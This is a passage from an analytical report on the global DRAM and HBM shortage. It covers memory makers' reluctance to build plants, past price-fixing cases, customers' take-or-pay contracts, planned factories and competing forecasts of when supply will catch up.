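Memory makers can't raise output quickly. Samsung ran its memory lines for 100% of the available time in the first nine months of 2026, so it had no idle machines to switch on. Much of the industry's growth in output used to come from shrinking memory cells to fit more on each wafer, but this is getting harder. SK hynix told analysts that building more factories doesn't automatically increase supply, because HBM takes more resources to make and finer processes now add less output, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). New machines also need cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, and Micron says the industry needs more of these halls. The newest DRAM depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

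These limits explain why supply will be tight in 2027. Space and machines were easier to get in 2024, but nobody started more plants then, probably because manufacturers remembered their losses in 2023.

Makers also have to judge whether AI companies will still want so much memory when a new plant opens. 이데일리's *3년치 HBM 완판…'AI 고점론’ 지운 SK하이닉스* (2026) describes a theory in Korea that chip demand has already peaked because AI investment may not pay off. It reports that SK hynix's record quarter dispelled the theory, but a record quarter in 2026 is weak evidence of demand in 2029. Altman has also given suppliers reason to doubt future demand by saying that some of the AI chips they plan to sell are meant for the same few buyers.

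An extra year of shortage can make a great difference to whether a new plant recovers its cost. Suppose a plant costs $20 billion and earns $8 billion a year during a shortage and $1 billion a year afterward. If the shortage lasts two years after the plant opens, the plant needs another four years to recover its cost. If the shortage lasts only one year, it needs another twelve, by which time much of its equipment will be out of date.

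SK hynix seems to have made similar calculations. 이데일리 reported that the company said in October its 2027 investment would be considerably larger but would come in stages, and that it would weigh profitability and how much future demand it could see. Shareholders have also encouraged caution. Micron said in March that it would spend more than $25 billion in fiscal 2026, above the $22.4 billion analysts expected, and the news overshadowed a generally upbeat forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026).

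### What a big maker loses by expanding

Market power could slow construction even without a conspiracy. Suppose a maker with a third of the market builds a plant that adds 10% to the world's supply. At the elasticity used above, the price falls by 47%. The maker sells 30% more memory, but its revenue drops by 31%, before counting the cost of the plant. If a maker with 9% of the market, roughly the share of China's CXMT, built the same plant, its revenue would rise by 12%, because the lower price would mostly reduce other companies' revenue.

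The result depends heavily on the elasticity, which rises over several years as customers redesign products or find new uses for cheap memory. If the elasticity were 0.5, the large maker's revenue would rise by 7% instead of falling, but it would be a close call whether that justified the cost of a plant.

US prosecutors also established that memory makers had conspired to fix DRAM prices around the turn of the century. Samsung pleaded guilty in 2005 and paid $300 million, and Hynix, now SK hynix, paid $185 million. Micron avoided a fine by cooperating. In 2010 the European Commission imposed fines totaling €331 million for price fixing in the same period. In 2018 American buyers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, alleging that they had held back supply in 2016 and 2017 to raise prices. A court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022 because each company could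 have watched its rivals and decided on its own to hold back supply.

That ruling shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell these explanations apart. Building slowly for fear of a glut looks the same as building slowly to keep prices up, and a company may have both motives. Internal documents would be the best evidence, especially any showing that one maker delayed a plant on the understanding that the others would too. Samsung's production lines are full, so it is not restricting supply by leaving existing machines idle, but it could still be doing so by delaying new plants.

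It is easier to test whether fear of a glut matters. If cleanrooms and machines were the only limit, a customer's promise to share the risk wouldn't change a maker's plans. But Micron raised its planned spending after announcing long-term agreements with customers in June (Micron, 2026). Its planned spending for fiscal 2027 rose from more than $35 billion in March to more than $50 billion by September. Its finance chief said the agreements made future demand clear enough to justify the increase. Prices also rose in those months, so the agreements may not fully explain the increase, but the sequence suggests that caution had been holding back some investment.

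### Customers who share the risk

Micron has signed 26 of these agreements, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). They are take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays for an agreed amount of memory whether or not it takes delivery. Micron expects them to bring in more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. Customers have backed them with $32 billion of financial commitments, mostly cash deposits, enough to cover more than half of what Micron plans to invest in fiscal 2027. Most of the contracts with agreed pricing terms have a minimum and a maximum price.

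SK hynix has five-year agreements with 14 large customers. The agreements include deposits and an agreed price range, and they cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Samsung plans to put 60–70% of its DRAM and flash capacity under long-term contracts, according to *삼성전자, 엔비디아도 넘은 '영업익 100조'...2028년에도 좋다* (권, 2026).

So large buyers are now giving memory makers much of the security they lacked, but OpenAI has announced nothing comparable. Its letters with Samsung and SK hynix didn't oblige it to buy anything. A deposit would do more to get a plant built than Altman's posts about wanting more memory.

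Micron's longest contracts end in 2031, and its first plant in New York won't produce wafers until 2030, so Micron will bear nearly all the risk of that plant itself. The contracts do little for PC owners, because many of the customers are cloud companies, which have reserved much of the new supply.

### The new factories

| Plant | Maker | Start of production |
|---|---|---|
| M15X, South Korea | SK hynix | Already open, full capacity due by the end of 2026 |
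| First Yongin plant, South Korea | SK hynix | 2027 |
| ID1, Idaho | Micron | Mid-2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | Micron | Mid-2027 |
| P5, South Korea | Samsung | 2028, as announced in November 2025 |
| Expansion in Japan | Micron | Second half of 2028 |
| ID2, Idaho | Micron | Late 2028 |
| First New York plant | Micron | 2030 |

These dates make the relief look closer than it is. A new plant usually takes several more quarters to produce much, so ID1 will add to supply mainly from 2028. SK hynix is using M15X to make more HBM4.

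CXMT has more reason to expand than the big three, but fewer means to do it. In December 2025 it applied to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4 billion) on the Shanghai stock exchange, partly for production lines. American export controls keep it from buying the most advanced equipment. In October 이데일리 carried a report that CXMT was going ahead with mass production of HBM3E even at a yield of 20%, which means throwing away four of every five it makes. That may make sense for China, which can't easily buy HBM abroad, but it uses up wafers that could have made far more DDR5 for PCs.

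### When the shortage might end

SK hynix gave the longest forecast, saying on 28 October 2026 that the shortage would probably last through 2030. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said on 30 September that 2027 and 2028 would be tighter than 2026 and that the company had no "line of sight" to a balanced market. Samsung said on 29 October that the shortage would get worse in 2027, but gave no forecast beyond that year. Son In-jun, an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities, said on 8 October that the real question was whether the boom would continue beyond 2028. The chief executive of the Taiwanese PC brand Acer believes the shortage can't last until 2030.

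Each company's forecast suits its business. Customers who expect years of scarcity are more willing to sign long contracts with SK hynix and Micron at high prices. Acer buys memory, so it benefits if its suppliers worry about a glut and its customers still expect laptops to be affordable.

The makers' own figures can support a shortage lasting until 2030, if read generously. Asked about HBM, SK hynix said customers want more than twice what it can supply. Micron expects the industry's DRAM output to grow by a little over 20% a year in 2027 and 2028. If all DRAM were that scarce and demand then stopped growing, output rising by 22% a year would catch up in three and a half years, in the spring of 2030. If customers want only 25% more than they can get, because some of them order twice to be safe, output would catch up in little more than a year.

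SK hynix expects DRAM demand to grow by around 25% in 2027, slightly faster than Micron expects supply to grow. If both forecasts are right, the gap between supply and demand would widen slightly over the year.

But customers can also learn to use less memory. Some have been switching from twelve-chip HBM stacks to eight-chip ones so they can build more AI processors from the same supply. SK hynix says denser chips will make up for much of the difference, so it doesn't expect to sell less. Still, if customers keep finding such savings while the plants due in 2027 and 2028 reach full output, Acer's chief executive could be right even if AI keeps growing.
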